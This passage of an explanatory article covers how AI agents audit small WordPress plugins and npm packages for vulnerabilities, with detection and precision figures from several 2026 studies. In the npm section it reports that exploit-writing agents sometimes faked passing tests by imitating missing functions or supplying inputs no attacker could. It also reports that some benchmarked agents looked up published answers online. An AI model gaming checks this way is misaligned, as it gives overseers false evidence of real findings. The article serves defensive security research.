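# AI agents auditing small or poorly maintained codebases: what they find, how often they are right, and how far this is from zero-day research

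## How an AI agent audits code, and how its success is measured

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break its security, for example by reading other people's data or running commands on the computer that hosts it. A code audit is a search for such flaws in the program's source code, the text that programmers write. Specialists have long done this by hand with some help from automated tools, and language models can now do a good part of it. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) write in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that AI-generated reports to open-source projects were mostly worthless at first but improved markedly a few months into 2026.

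Much of the code that needs auditing consists of small plugins and packages written by people their users don't know. WordPress runs over 42.5% of all websites, and the security of its plugins varies because anyone can publish one (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*). The npm registry, from which JavaScript programmers download ready-made code, holds millions more such packages.

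*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) defines an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop, for instance to read a file or run a command, until it considers its task done. An auditing agent is one that searches code for security flaws and decides its own next steps. In a low-direction audit, a person supplies only the target and a short instruction. One instruction that Neef and colleagues tried was "Find vuln.", followed by a few rules, such as staying off the internet and writing the results to a file.

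### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a neighbourhood tool library has a website where members look up and reserve drills and ladders. A volunteer wrote it some years ago in 1,800 lines of Python, with a database of tools, members and loans. Someone copies the code onto an isolated machine, starts an agent and types, "Look for security vulnerabilities in this repository and write a report."

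The agent begins by mapping the code. It lists the files, opens the readme and locates the table that matches each web address to the function that handles it. It finds that nine pages accept text from visitors, that four of those need no login, and that two files contain all the database commands.

It then searches those two files. Most databases take commands in a language called SQL, and the function behind the public tool search builds its SQL command by pasting the visitor's search words into a command that the volunteer wrote. This is the usual cause of an SQL injection, because the database receives a single string of text, cannot separate the visitor's words from the programmer's, and may carry out both.

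To check its suspicion, the agent traces the input backwards from the database command to the search page. The search words pass through one helper function, which trims spaces and shortens long entries, but nothing neutralises characters that have a meaning in SQL. The loan page pastes a loan number into a command in the same way, but an earlier line converts the value to a whole number and rejects anything else, so the agent drops its suspicion of that page.

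To test the suspected flaw, the agent starts the website on the isolated machine, fills the database with invented members and sends a harmless search containing a character that SQL treats as punctuation. The database returns a syntax error, which strongly suggests that it is treating the visitor's text as part of the command. A second harmless search makes the page list tools that the volunteer had marked as hidden. This search is a proof of concept, an input or procedure that shows a reported flaw can be triggered. The agent rewrites the function with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the search words to the database separately. It then repeats the second search, confirms that the hidden tools no longer appear and writes the report.

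*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes the same cycle in general terms. The model generates hypotheses, chooses tool actions to test them and refines them based on the results. Real audits do not always follow this cycle. When Momeu and Sen gave Claude Opus 5.5 no guidance beyond the request, it stored the output of an error-detecting tool for only three of its 99 findings, and readers had to trust its claims about the rest. Almost all of its findings were real, so in that study the missing tests mostly meant that someone else had more checking to do. Two audits of the same code with the same prompt also find different flaws.

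Security teams that audit a lot of code tend to divide the work that the tool-library agent did in one session into separate steps. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) sets out six. The team first writes a threat model, which states which people and inputs the software trusts and therefore what counts as a vulnerability. It then builds a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the program. After that, it repeats discovery, verification, triage and patching. Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious enough to act on, though Anthropic makes the first of these checks part of verification.

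Anthropic found that agents asked to discover and verify flaws at the same time threw out real ones that a separate verifier would have confirmed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) also advises developers to separate the two tasks. Among teams Anthropic worked with, adding a second agent told to disprove each finding roughly halved the share of findings that nobody could exploit, and requiring that agent to build a proof of concept brought false alarms close to zero. Anthropic sells the model in question and reports these figures as its partners' experience, without a controlled comparison.

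### What a good report contains

Aniszczyk and colleagues put the time a developer needs to review one vulnerability report at between one and eight hours. A good report keeps that near the lower end. For the tool library it would contain:

- the location, meaning the file, function and line, with the path that the search words take to the database;
- the vulnerability class, here SQL injection;
- the severity, with the reasons for it;
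- the steps to reproduce the flaw on a stated version of the code, including the proof of concept;
- a proposed fix, preferably with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

Aniszczyk and colleagues also want the reporter to disclose how AI was used. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, would also ask for the prompt, the model, the tools the agent could use, and whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model. The prompt is useful evidence because a focused investigation and a request for anything alarming can produce similar-looking reports.

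Models most often go wrong on severity, usually by rating it too high. An SQL injection is critical if any visitor can trigger it but, as Anthropic notes, not an issue if only an administrator's configuration file can. Anthropic therefore has the model write down who can reach the flaw, what conditions an attack requires and how many people it would affect before assigning a rating. In the tool library, a high rating is fair because anyone on the internet can reach the search page and the same database holds the members' details.

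### Vulnerability classes

A vulnerability class is a recurring type of security flaw with a known cause. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue, lists over 900 types of weakness, but a handful account for most of what auditing agents report in small web projects. Many of these are taint-style flaws, in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation without adequate checks. Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) study four in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*: command injection, code injection, path traversal and prototype pollution. Neef and colleagues add SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

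| Class | Cause | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Input becomes part of a database command | Send command and input separately |
| Command injection | Input becomes part of a command to the operating system | Start the program directly, with the input as a plain argument |
| Code injection | The program runs input as program code | Parse the input as data and never run it |
| Path traversal | A file name from outside leads out of the intended folder | Work out the full path and check that it lies inside the folder |
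| Cross-site scripting | A web page shows input in a form that other visitors' browsers run as code | Encode the input for the place where it appears |
| Prototype pollution | Input changes the shared template from which JavaScript objects inherit properties | Refuse the property names that reach the template |

An access-control flaw lets a user read or do something the application should forbid. If the tool library's loan page checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the loan belongs to that visitor, any member can read everyone's loans by changing the number in the web address. This is called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, and GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* lists it among the strengths of the company's own auditing agent. Every line of the loan page may be correct, so to notice the missing check, an auditor has to work out who should be able to see what.

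Memory-safety flaws occur mainly in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory it should not. Momeu and Sen give an example from a library for secure remote connections. One function returns text stored in a block of memory, and the next call to the same function frees that block. A program that still uses the first result then reads memory that may hold something else. Returning a copy of the text would fix the flaw. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, exploiting a memory-safety flaw often requires controlling how the program lays out its memory, whereas exploiting a simple web flaw may take a few lines of code.

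### Older tools: static analysis and fuzzing

*Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, a 2017 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Cohen, Cupif and colleagues, describes static analysis as examining software for weaknesses without executing it. Most static analysis tools apply fixed rules. Semgrep, a common one, matches patterns in the code, and a rule against pasting text into SQL commands would probably flag the tool library's search function. A simple version of that rule would also flag the harmless loan page. It would not catch the missing ownership check, which has no pattern to match.

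*SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluation that NIST ran from 2018 to 2023, in which such tools found simpler bugs more readily than complex ones across every language and code base.

Fuzzing instead runs the program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes or other signs of error. Its findings are easy to believe because they come from errors that occurred when the program ran, but it tests only the paths that those inputs take. It also needs a signal that something has gone wrong. The tool library does not crash when it lists a hidden ladder, so an ordinary fuzzer cannot detect the failure.

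An auditing agent can read code, as a static analyser does, and run it, as a fuzzer does. It can also infer what the programmer intended from comments, documentation and names. But it is less consistent than the older tools, which apply the same rules throughout the code. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) compares two ways of using a model to find bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws, in eleven web applications. The first uses symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that break a stated condition. With an agent doing the setup, this method found 221 bugs that the researchers could reproduce. The same model, asked to look for bugs directly, reported 1,824 but missed a third of the 221, mostly bugs triggered by unusual values at the limits of the allowed input. Agents can also operate the older tools themselves, and CSET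 expects much of the benefit to come from this.

### Precision and detection rate

Two numbers describe how well an audit went. Precision is the share of reported findings that prove real; some reports call it the true positive rate. The detection rate is the share of flaws known to be present that the agent finds, and the technical literature mostly calls it recall. Cohen and colleagues give the formulas:

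precision = real findings ÷ (real findings + false findings)

detection rate = flaws found ÷ (flaws found + flaws missed)

Suppose a tester plants eight flaws in a copy of the tool library's website that has no other flaws. An agent files ten reports, of which six describe six different planted flaws and four are wrong. Its precision is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, and its detection rate is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. A second agent files thirty reports, of which eight describe the eight planted flaws and 22 are wrong. Its detection rate is 100%, and its precision is 8 ÷ 30, or about 27%. At one to eight hours per report, the 22 false alarms would take the volunteer between 22 and 176 hours.

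Precision, the share of findings that are real, is easier to measure because someone can in principle check every report, but it depends on what counts as real. One team in Anthropic's guide had a 40% false positive rate even though every finding came with a working proof of concept, because the developers rejected flaws outside the project's threat model. Precision also doesn't account for duplicates. Momeu and Sen's repeated audits of one package produced 838 findings, and the model that judged them called only one false, a precision of over 99%. Those findings covered just 86 distinct defects, 35 of them already public.

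The detection rate, or recall, is harder to measure because it depends on knowing every flaw in the code, and nobody has a full list for ordinary working software. Cohen and colleagues therefore mark recall as not applicable to production code, and Momeu and Sen count distinct new defects instead. Of the 51 defects in their count that were not yet public, 15 turned up in only one audit, so further audits would probably have found more.

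Researchers who want a detection rate therefore test agents on old versions of software whose flaws have since become public, often through a CVE record, a public catalogue entry for one disclosed vulnerability. They usually can't also measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. A report that matches no CVE record may be a false alarm or a new discovery, and finding out which takes hours. Neef and colleagues could not validate all of their more than 1,600 findings, so they give a detection rate for a few known flaws but no precision.

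Testing agents on published flaws brings a second difficulty, because the answers may be in the model's training data or easy to find online. In preliminary runs by Neef and colleagues, some agents went online and found the published vulnerability reports. Anthropic says a main reason for testing its model Claude Mythos Preview on undiscovered flaws was that the model might have memorized solutions to known ones. Planting new flaws avoids memorization, but planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. The tools in NIST's evaluation found planted and natural flaws at different rates, and Delaitre and colleagues concluded that the planted bugs needed to be better.

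### Small is not the same as poorly maintained

A codebase is small if it has few lines of code, and poorly maintained if few people look after it, its last release is old, or reports go unanswered. The tool library is both, but a tiny package can be well maintained, and a program of a million lines can depend on one overworked volunteer.

A codebase's size affects how an agent can search it. Ni and colleagues measured the JavaScript in 17,151 npm packages released or updated in December 2025 and found that nine in ten held fewer than about 147,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Current models can take in 200,000 to a million tokens at once, so an agent could in principle read most packages whole. How well a codebase is maintained affects what an agent can find, since simple flaws survive where nobody has looked, and whether a report leads to a fix.

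Studies usually select their targets by size or ecosystem, and rarely by how well they are maintained. Ni and colleagues drew their new packages from recent releases that contained suspicious code patterns, choosing a sample that varied in size, file count and number of dependencies. Recently updated packages are, if anything, less likely to be abandoned. Neef and colleagues chose WordPress plugins with a recently published flaw and a public proof of concept. These plugins ranged from about 12,000 to 350,000 lines, and all had received updates by the time of the study. Neglect may partly explain high scores on such targets, but neither sample can be used to measure how much.

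### What counts as a zero-day

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, whatever its class or difficulty. Anthropic uses the term this way for the thousands of flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, which it describes as previously unknown to the developers. NIST's glossary entry for *zero day attack* refers to a previously unknown vulnerability without specifying who must be unaware of it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, count any vulnerability without a released fix, although they trace the term to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. A flaw that a maintainer has known about and ignored for a year is therefore still a zero-day by their definition, but not by the stricter one above.

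The absence of a CVE record is little evidence of whether a package is vulnerable. Ni and colleagues had access to a private collection of npm packages with vulnerable code and no CVE records. Some lacked a record because hardly anyone downloaded them, and others because their developers assumed that whoever used the package would check the input first.

None of these definitions covers difficulty or how far the agent worked alone, which is measured on a separate scale. The SQL injection in the tool library's search page is a zero-day when the agent finds it, even though it is a textbook mistake. The 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being among the most secure, was also a zero-day. OpenBSD is heavily audited code, meaning that experts and automated testing tools have examined it for years, whereas only the volunteer had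 ever read the website's code. CSET observes that most security flaws discovered each year are variants of familiar patterns, so an agent can find many zero-days without finding a difficult one.

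## WordPress plugins: finding four known flaws

In June 2026, Neef and colleagues at two Berlin universities measured how reliably agents find familiar kinds of flaw in ordinary plugins. They gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, each in an outdated version with one known flaw, and counted how often the agent's report described that flaw. The flaws had become public in September and October 2025, and an attacker could exploit each one without logging in. Before the experiment, the researchers confirmed that all four flaws could be exploited.

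| Plugin | Lines of PHP code | Active installations | Known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormGent | 330,925 | over 1,000 | Path traversal |
| Popup Builder Block | 12,156 | over 60,000 | SQL injection |
| Responsive Lightbox | 17,462 | over 100,000 | Stored cross-site scripting |
| W3 Total Cache | 351,690 | over 900,000 | Command injection |

Each model audited each plugin three times with each of five prompts, for a total of 60 attempts per model. The 360 attempts took 32 hours, a little over five minutes each, and produced 360 reports with more than 1,600 findings. The agents could read all of the code but had no running WordPress site on which to test suspected flaws. Two of the researchers searched the reports for the known flaws and counted a detection only if the vulnerability class, web address and input parameter matched the public proof of concept.

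### Detection rates

| Model | Detection rate | Without Responsive Lightbox | Same outcome in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 84% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 64% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 64% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 47% | 62% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 47% | 50% |

Claude found the known flaw in 38 of its 60 attempts. MiniMax, whose weights anyone can download, did as well as the commercial models from Google and OpenAI. Some of the differences between models may come from the software they ran in, because each commercial model ran in its own company's command-line program and the open models ran in OpenCode.

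No model found the flaw in Responsive Lightbox, so that plugin lowers every rate in the table. Without it, Claude, the best model, has a detection rate of 84% (38 of 45 attempts), 21 percentage points higher than with it. Because the test has only four plugins, neither rate is a good estimate of how Claude would do on WordPress plugins in general.

A plugin's size was a poor predictor of how hard its flaw was to find. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 found the path traversal flaw in FormGent with every prompt, although the plugin has 331,000 lines. The flaw that every model missed was in a plugin about a twentieth as long. The commercial models did better than the self-hosted ones on the SQL injection flaw in Popup Builder Block, but worse on the flaw in W3 Total Cache.

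For comparison, the researchers also scanned the plugins with the free edition of Semgrep, a pattern-matching tool, using its public rules for PHP, WordPress and general security. It reported 19 issues but none of the four known flaws, even though all four are taint-style flaws, a type such tools are designed to find. Neef and colleagues note that custom or more advanced rules might have done better. But someone would have to write those rules, which the agents did not need.

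### Naming the vulnerability class

The shortest of the five prompts was "Find vuln." Two others were requests to find anything in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the main security risks in web applications. One was brief, and the other described the auditor's role at length and laid out a four-step procedure. The last two had the same wording as those two, except that they named the class of the known flaw, such as SQL injection.

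Naming the class of flaw in the prompt generally helped. Claude reached its highest rates with the two prompts that named it, and the brief one gave the best result for three of the six models. MiniMax was an exception and did best with the brief general prompt and worst with the long specific one. Prompt length mattered little overall, as Qwen 3.5 did better with long prompts and GPT-5.4 with short ones. Prompts that named a class also tended to produce fewer findings, while open-ended prompts could produce many, including 48 in one of Claude's reports.

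A person auditing unfamiliar code doesn't know which class of flaw to name in the prompt. Of each model's 60 attempts, 24 included this hint, so the rates in the table are probably somewhat higher than a low-direction audit would achieve. Neef and colleagues defend the hint by arguing that an auditor could repeat the prompt for each of the common classes. Each run takes only five minutes, but most of them would look for a class of flaw that the plugin may not contain. The researchers never tried a prompt that named the wrong class, so we don't know how many false alarms it would cause.

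Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, got a different result on longer prompts. They tested four models on a commercial-grade TypeScript codebase, using either a minimal instruction or one that added a role, a table of vulnerability categories and advice on avoiding false alarms. All four models found more confirmed flaws with the longer prompt. GPT-5.5 went from an average of 80 per run to 86.5, and the weaker GLM-5.1 from 30.5 to 71.5. The two experiments measured different things, since the Berlin team looked for one particular flaw per plugin and Galea Curmi and Wilde counted every flaw that survived their review. The table of categories may also work partly as a list of classes to check, which would fit the Berlin result on naming the class.

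### The flaw that every model missed

Responsive Lightbox displays images in an overlay on top of the page. If an administrator turns on an option for comments, the plugin also rewrites links that visitors post in comments. It first escapes the visitor's text, converting characters with a special meaning in HTML into harmless equivalents. Then it edits the link with a regular expression, a search pattern that treats the link as plain text and doesn't track where one HTML attribute ends and the next begins. Escaping protects a value only if those boundaries stay in place, so the edit can undo the protection and let part of a comment run as code in other visitors' browsers.

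*CVE-2025-9710* (2025), the entry for this flaw in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces it to how the plugin modifies HTML attributes and lists 2.5.3 as the first safe version. A more robust design would change the link with an HTML parser and escape the values as the final step.

Six models, each run three times with each of five prompts, failed in all 90 attempts. The researchers suspected a mistake of their own, so they repeated the public proof of concept on the same version and found that it still worked. They then read the models' reasoning logs and found that models that had examined the right lines wrongly concluded that cross-site scripting was impossible there because the code escaped the input. Neef and colleagues also suggest that, because the comment option is off by default, the models may have assumed its code was inactive and skipped it.

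The plugin's developers had trouble with this code too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15386* (2026) describes another stored cross-site scripting flaw in the same comment feature, again caused by faulty replacement rules. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists every version from 1.7.0 until the fix in 2.6.1 as affected. The version in the Berlin test therefore contained both flaws, and this one was still present in the release that fixed the first.

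Neef and colleagues also treat the 90 failures as a sign that the models had not memorised the published records. That is reasonable for this flaw, but the failures are weak evidence about the other three, which the models found.

### What repeated runs add

Neef and colleagues recommend running an audit several times. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of finding a certain flaw in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that it misses the flaw *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one detection is:

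1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If runs were independent, Claude's average rate of 63% would mean that three runs find a flaw about 95% of the time. The published figures imply that Claude found the flaw at least once in 15 of the 20 combinations of four plugins and five prompts, or 75%. Claude had the same outcome in all three runs for 15 combinations. Five of those are the failures on Responsive Lightbox, and the other ten must all be successes, which account for 30 of the 38 detections. The remaining eight are spread across the five combinations with mixed outcomes, each of which has at least one. (With only nine successes, the mixed combinations would have to hold 11 detections, and they can hold ten at most.) The same reasoning gives exact figures for two other models.

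| Model | Average of one run | Three runs, if independent | Three runs, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 95% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 47% | 85% | 55% |

The prediction is too high because it uses an average, and some flaws are found much more often than others. If an agent always found half of the flaws and never found the other half, its average would be 50% and the formula would predict 88% after three runs, but the true figure would stay at 50% however many times the audit was repeated. Gemini came close to this, as its first run succeeded in ten combinations and the next two runs added none.

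Claude's results include both cases. On the three plugins other than Responsive Lightbox, it found the flaw at least once with every prompt, so repetition helped there, as the formula predicts. On Responsive Lightbox it found nothing in 15 attempts. A model that takes escaping as proof of safety will make the same mistake whenever it reads those lines, and if *p* is zero the formula gives zero for any number of runs. Fifteen failures rule out a *p* anywhere near 63%, but they don't prove that it is zero, because an agent with an 18% chance per attempt would still fail 15 times in a row about once in 20.

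The total can also stay the same from run to run while individual results change. Qwen 3.5 detected seven flaws out of 20 in each of its three runs, but half of its combinations changed between found and missed.

Larger experiments show the same limits. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns old security fixes into search rules and has a small model judge each piece of code that matches. In ten runs on one version of Pillow, a Python image library, the system reported between 125 and 147 suspicious places per run and 243 different places across all ten. Only 56 appeared in every run. A second run added 32 places on average, and a third added 18. That version of Pillow also contained 21 flaws that became public later, and the ten runs found four of them. Sixteen never reached the model, because no rule matched them or an early filter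 removed them, so more runs could not have found them.

A different model may help more than another run of the same one. When Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and software twice each, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that combination found across its two runs. Even with two runs, the best combination found only 160 of the 265 confirmed flaws found by all 24 combined. Using different models has limits too, since six models from five companies had the same blind spot on Responsive Lightbox.

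Repeating a scan also adds work, because every run brings new reports to check. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the detected reference flaws appeared in all five repetitions of a scan, but only 14% of the models' additional reports did. How often a finding recurs may therefore help with triage, although a finding that appears in only one run can still be real.

### The findings nobody checked

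The six models made 167 detections. Even if each accounts for a separate finding, about nine in ten of the more than 1,600 findings remain unchecked. The experiment therefore cannot show how precise the models were or how many previously unknown flaws they found. Checking every finding would have taken at least 1,600 hours at the one to eight hours per report that Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate, though many were surely duplicates. In a summary for the Berlin University Alliance, Neef and colleagues report noticing many false positives, but they did not count them. Claude reported several times as many findings as Gemini or GPT-5.4, so its lead in detection may have come with many more false alarms, or with more real flaws that nobody confirmed.

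In a diploma thesis from Greece, *Static Code Analysis Using Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection in Web Plugins*, Papazis (2026) ran four open-weight models on the vulnerable and repaired versions of ten WordPress plugins. The models found between one and six of the ten known flaws in the vulnerable versions. For the repaired versions, Papazis described the old flaw and asked whether it was present, and the models wrongly reported it in four to six of the ten plugins.

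These rates are rough because each test ran only once, and they may overstate the models' errors. In one repaired plugin, all four models pointed to weaknesses in the new protection that Papazis considered technically valid, but these findings counted as false alarms because the official record listed the version as fixed. The question was also leading, and an agent that searches freely may err at a different rate. Still, the result suggests that a model that recognises a vulnerable pattern can't be relied on to notice that someone has repaired it.

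### Exposed log files in 300 plugins

In September 2026 a member of the Berlin team published *Plug 'n' Pray* (Neef, 2026), a study with a narrower question and much more checking. It looked for plugins that write log files, which record events and errors for debugging. If a log is in a folder that the web server publishes, anyone who knows its address may be able to read it. Some logs contain passwords or password-reset codes. In 2025 a log exposed by the plugin Post SMTP put 400,000 websites at risk of a takeover.

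Neef took the 300 most-installed plugins, which account for about three quarters of all installations from the official WordPress directory. For each one, a script set up a fresh WordPress site in an isolated container, with the plugin and a test account for every type of user. Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in three phases:

- It read the code for places that write log files, and traced where each file goes, what triggers it and what it contains. If there were none, the analysis ended here.
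- It identified whatever protects the file, such as a random name or a server rule that denies access.
- It triggered the logging on the running site and tried to fetch the file over the web.

The script then deleted the site, and Neef later rebuilt it to reproduce each finding by hand. The instructions specified which PHP functions to look for and the order of the work, so this audit was far more guided than a low-direction one.

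The agent ran out of time on 13 plugins. Among the remaining 287, it reported 81 log files in 62 plugins. Neef reproduced 79 of them as described, a precision of 98%, and the other two had only minor errors, such as a wrong location. The whole analysis would have cost about $258 at Anthropic's standard prices, or less than a dollar per plugin.

To look for plugins the agent had missed, Neef wrote a conventional script that flags any code resembling a log write. The script flagged 165 plugins, of which 65 write log files and 100 do not. Together, the two methods found 69 plugins that write log files. The agent found 62 of these, a detection rate of 90%. Six of its seven misses were plugins on which it timed out, and excluding those six, its detection rate was 98%. Both rates could be too high, because a plugin that both methods missed would not be counted. The script found three more of the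 69 than the agent did, but someone had to sort through its 100 false alarms.

The high precision means that most of the log files exist as the agent described them, which is a much easier standard to meet than being a vulnerability. Of the 81 files, 22 have guessable addresses and no effective protection against visitors who try them. None of those 22 exists on a default installation, because an administrator must first turn logging on or change the code. Neef found nothing that called for urgent disclosure and reports no CVE records or fixes. Neef plans to review the findings again, contact developers where necessary and publish the data after they have had time to respond.

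Whether the 22 files count as flaws depends on the threat model. The Responsive Lightbox flaw also requires an option that is off by default, but it still received a CVE record. About 41% of the log files rely for protection at least partly on a configuration file that works on Apache web servers but not on NGINX ones. Neef's first recommendation is to keep logs out of the published folders.

### Plugins with few maintainers

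Plugins with over 100,000 installations, the minimum in Neef's sample, tend to have active developers. Sucuri's *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026), a guest post on the website-security company's blog, covers small plugins that had gone a long time without updates. Its author thought a plugin with 600 installations and no release for two years could be a better target than a popular one updated last week. Claude Opus 4.8, a successor to the model that led in Berlin, read the code of dozens of these plugins and flagged possible vulnerabilities. The author then tried to reproduce each one on a test site, alongside an identical site without the plugin.

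Sixteen vulnerabilities remained, most of which had not been reported before. They include an SQL injection that any subscriber could exploit and predictable reservation codes in a booking system. One of the most common patterns was an access-control flaw like the one on the tool library's loan page, where the code didn't check who owned the requested record.

Several suspected flaws looked convincing but could not be exploited when tested. In one plugin, a visitor's text went straight into a database command, and Claude rated an SQL injection as highly likely. The attack failed on the running site because WordPress automatically puts backslashes in front of quotation marks in incoming text. Developers normally remove them, but this developer had forgotten to. Claude had overlooked this escaping, the opposite of the mistake in Responsive Lightbox, where the models trusted escaping that a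 later step had undone. The query still needs repair, because removing the backslashes without also switching to a parameterised query would make the flaw exploitable.

Sucuri does not report how many suspected flaws were not confirmed, so precision cannot be calculated for these 16 cases either. The plugins' names remain private until their maintainers have had a chance to fix the flaws.

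## npm packages: finding and confirming new injection flaws

In the WordPress audits, someone had to confirm each suspected flaw by testing it on a running site. Software can do much of that testing for npm packages, because a package exports functions for other programs to call. A test can be a short script that loads the package, calls one of those functions and checks what happened. Ni and colleagues built LLMVD.js around such tests and described it in April 2026. It is a chain of four agents that searches a package for taint-style flaws and confirms a flaw only if a test triggers it.

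### The flaw in arpping

Ni and colleagues illustrate the kind of flaw they look for with arpping, a package that finds devices on a local network. Its ping function takes a list of network addresses. For each one, it joins the word "ping", some options and the address into a line of text, which it passes to exec. This function of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, runs the text in the operating system's shell. The shell treats certain characters as separators between commands, so in version 2.0.0 anyone who controls the address can add a command of their own.

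This is command injection. Like the SQL injection in the tool library, it happens because input and command are combined in one string. Cassel, Sabino and colleagues (2025), in *NODEMEDIC-FINE*, recommend replacing exec with execFile, which takes the program's name and its arguments separately. It would also make sense for arpping to reject anything that isn't a valid network address, because ping could still read an unexpected argument as an option. *arpping vulnerabilities*, a page in the security company Snyk's database, lists all twelve releases before 3.0.0 as vulnerable. The earliest came out in September 2018, and version 3.0.0 in February 2021.

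The flaw in arpping is dangerous in a website that lets visitors type in an address, but not in a script that scans a fixed list of addresses on the programmer's own network. A package's author rarely knows which kind of program will use it.

### Four agents and one automatic check

LLMVD.js divides the audit among four agents, each with its own instructions and its own fresh context.

The Finder scans the package for the one vulnerability class named in its prompt. It lists the files, searches for patterns such as calls to exec, and reads the suspicious files. For each candidate, it records the file, the line, the code that looks wrong, and the exported functions that lead there. It is instructed to include doubtful cases. In arpping, it would record the line that calls exec and the ping function that contains it.

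The Judge examines one candidate at a time to determine whether outside input can reach the dangerous line without an adequate check. It has to treat every exported function as open to attack. Without that rule, an agent might dismiss the arpping flaw because nothing inside the package calls `ping` with hostile input.

The Constraints Inferencer then writes down which function a test must call, what kind of input that function takes and which checks the input has to pass. For arpping, it would note that ping takes a list.

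Finally, the Exploiter writes a script that meets these conditions, runs it, reads any error messages and revises the script. Each agent can take at most 54 steps, and the system makes up to three attempts at a package if no test succeeds.

Ordinary software, and not the model, decides whether a test succeeded. It looks for a harmless side effect specific to each class.

| Class | Effect that counts as success |
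|---|---|
| Command injection | A marker file appears |
| Code injection | A marker function runs |
| Path traversal | The script prints the contents of a marker file outside the package |
| Prototype pollution | A newly created object has inherited an extra property |

Before each command injection test, the software deletes the old marker file so that an earlier success can't count twice.

Running the tests also gives the model feedback it can use to revise its work. *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2025) describes a system that writes proofs of concept for previously reported npm flaws. Only 36% of its successful proofs of concept worked at the first attempt, and successful ones took about four rounds of revision on average.

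LLMVD.js runs without human help, but people wrote the instructions for every stage and named the class of flaw. It is therefore more guided than an audit where the agent gets little direction.

### What a successful test leaves open

A marker file shows that a command ran. It doesn't show that an attacker could have made it run. Ni and colleagues therefore inspected every successful test by hand and rejected those in which the script:

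- replaced one of Node.js's own functions with a substitute, usually to imitate an operating system or program that was missing;
- relied on an oddly named file that already existed, or changed the system's settings;
- called internal code, tests or examples instead of the functions that the package exports;
- passed JavaScript's shared object template straight into the package, which an attacker normally can't do;
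- needed an outside tool, such as a web browser.

Among packages known to contain a flaw, the researchers rejected 69 successful tests. Of these, 41 concerned prototype pollution, and in 34 of the 41 the script had supplied the shared template as input. The usual fault was an imitated environment for command injection (11 of 14) and the use of internal code for path traversal (5 of 6).

The automatic check was much less reliable on packages that nobody had selected for a known flaw.

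| Packages | Tested | Passed the automatic check | Valid after manual review | Share of passes that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | 517 | 490 | 433 | 88% |
| Private collection | 259 | 256 | 244 | 95% |
| Recent releases | 260 | 84 | 36 | 43% |

A likely reason is that every package in the first two groups has a real flaw for the Exploiter to trigger. In a package without one, the agent can produce the marker only by bending the rules of the test, and an agent told to be "creative and persistent" sometimes does. Ni and colleagues consider their manual review strict and were still examining the 48 rejected cases among the recent releases, so some of those may turn out to be real.

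The published reasons for rejecting a finding don't mention packages that are meant to run commands. A test on such a package succeeds without revealing a flaw. Cassel and colleagues, whose rule-based tool also confirms its findings by execution, examined 113 of its successes in detail and found that only 70 were vulnerabilities. In 39 of the other 43, the package was meant to run arbitrary commands or simply passed its input to a dangerous function. All 113 were command or code injections, as are 29 of the 36 flaws that Ni and colleagues validated in recent releases. Ni and colleagues' reviewers may have set aside packages that are meant to run commands. If they didn't, and Cassel and colleagues' proportion applied, about 11 of the 29 would not be vulnerabilities.

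### Why small packages suit language models

Ni and colleagues collected 17,151 recent packages, at least 90% of which would fit in their model's 400,000-token context window. An agent could therefore hold most of these packages in context in full, including functions in different files that are dangerous only in combination. In practice, it searches for relevant files and reads only those, so it can also work on packages larger than its window.

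LLMVD.js failed to trigger a flaw more often in larger packages, and it missed some flaws after filling its context with a large, irrelevant part of the package. The benchmark packages are also much smaller than those on npm today. Nine in ten are below about 32,000 tokens, compared with about 147,000 for the same share of current npm packages, so the benchmark scores probably overstate slightly how well it would do on current packages.

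The token counts leave out most of the code a package depends on, because npm packages normally list their dependencies rather than include them. A typical package relies directly or indirectly on about 80 others, according to *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection* (Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues, 2026). What one of those packages does to an input may determine whether the input is still dangerous when it reaches exec.

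### Where rule-based tools lose track of JavaScript

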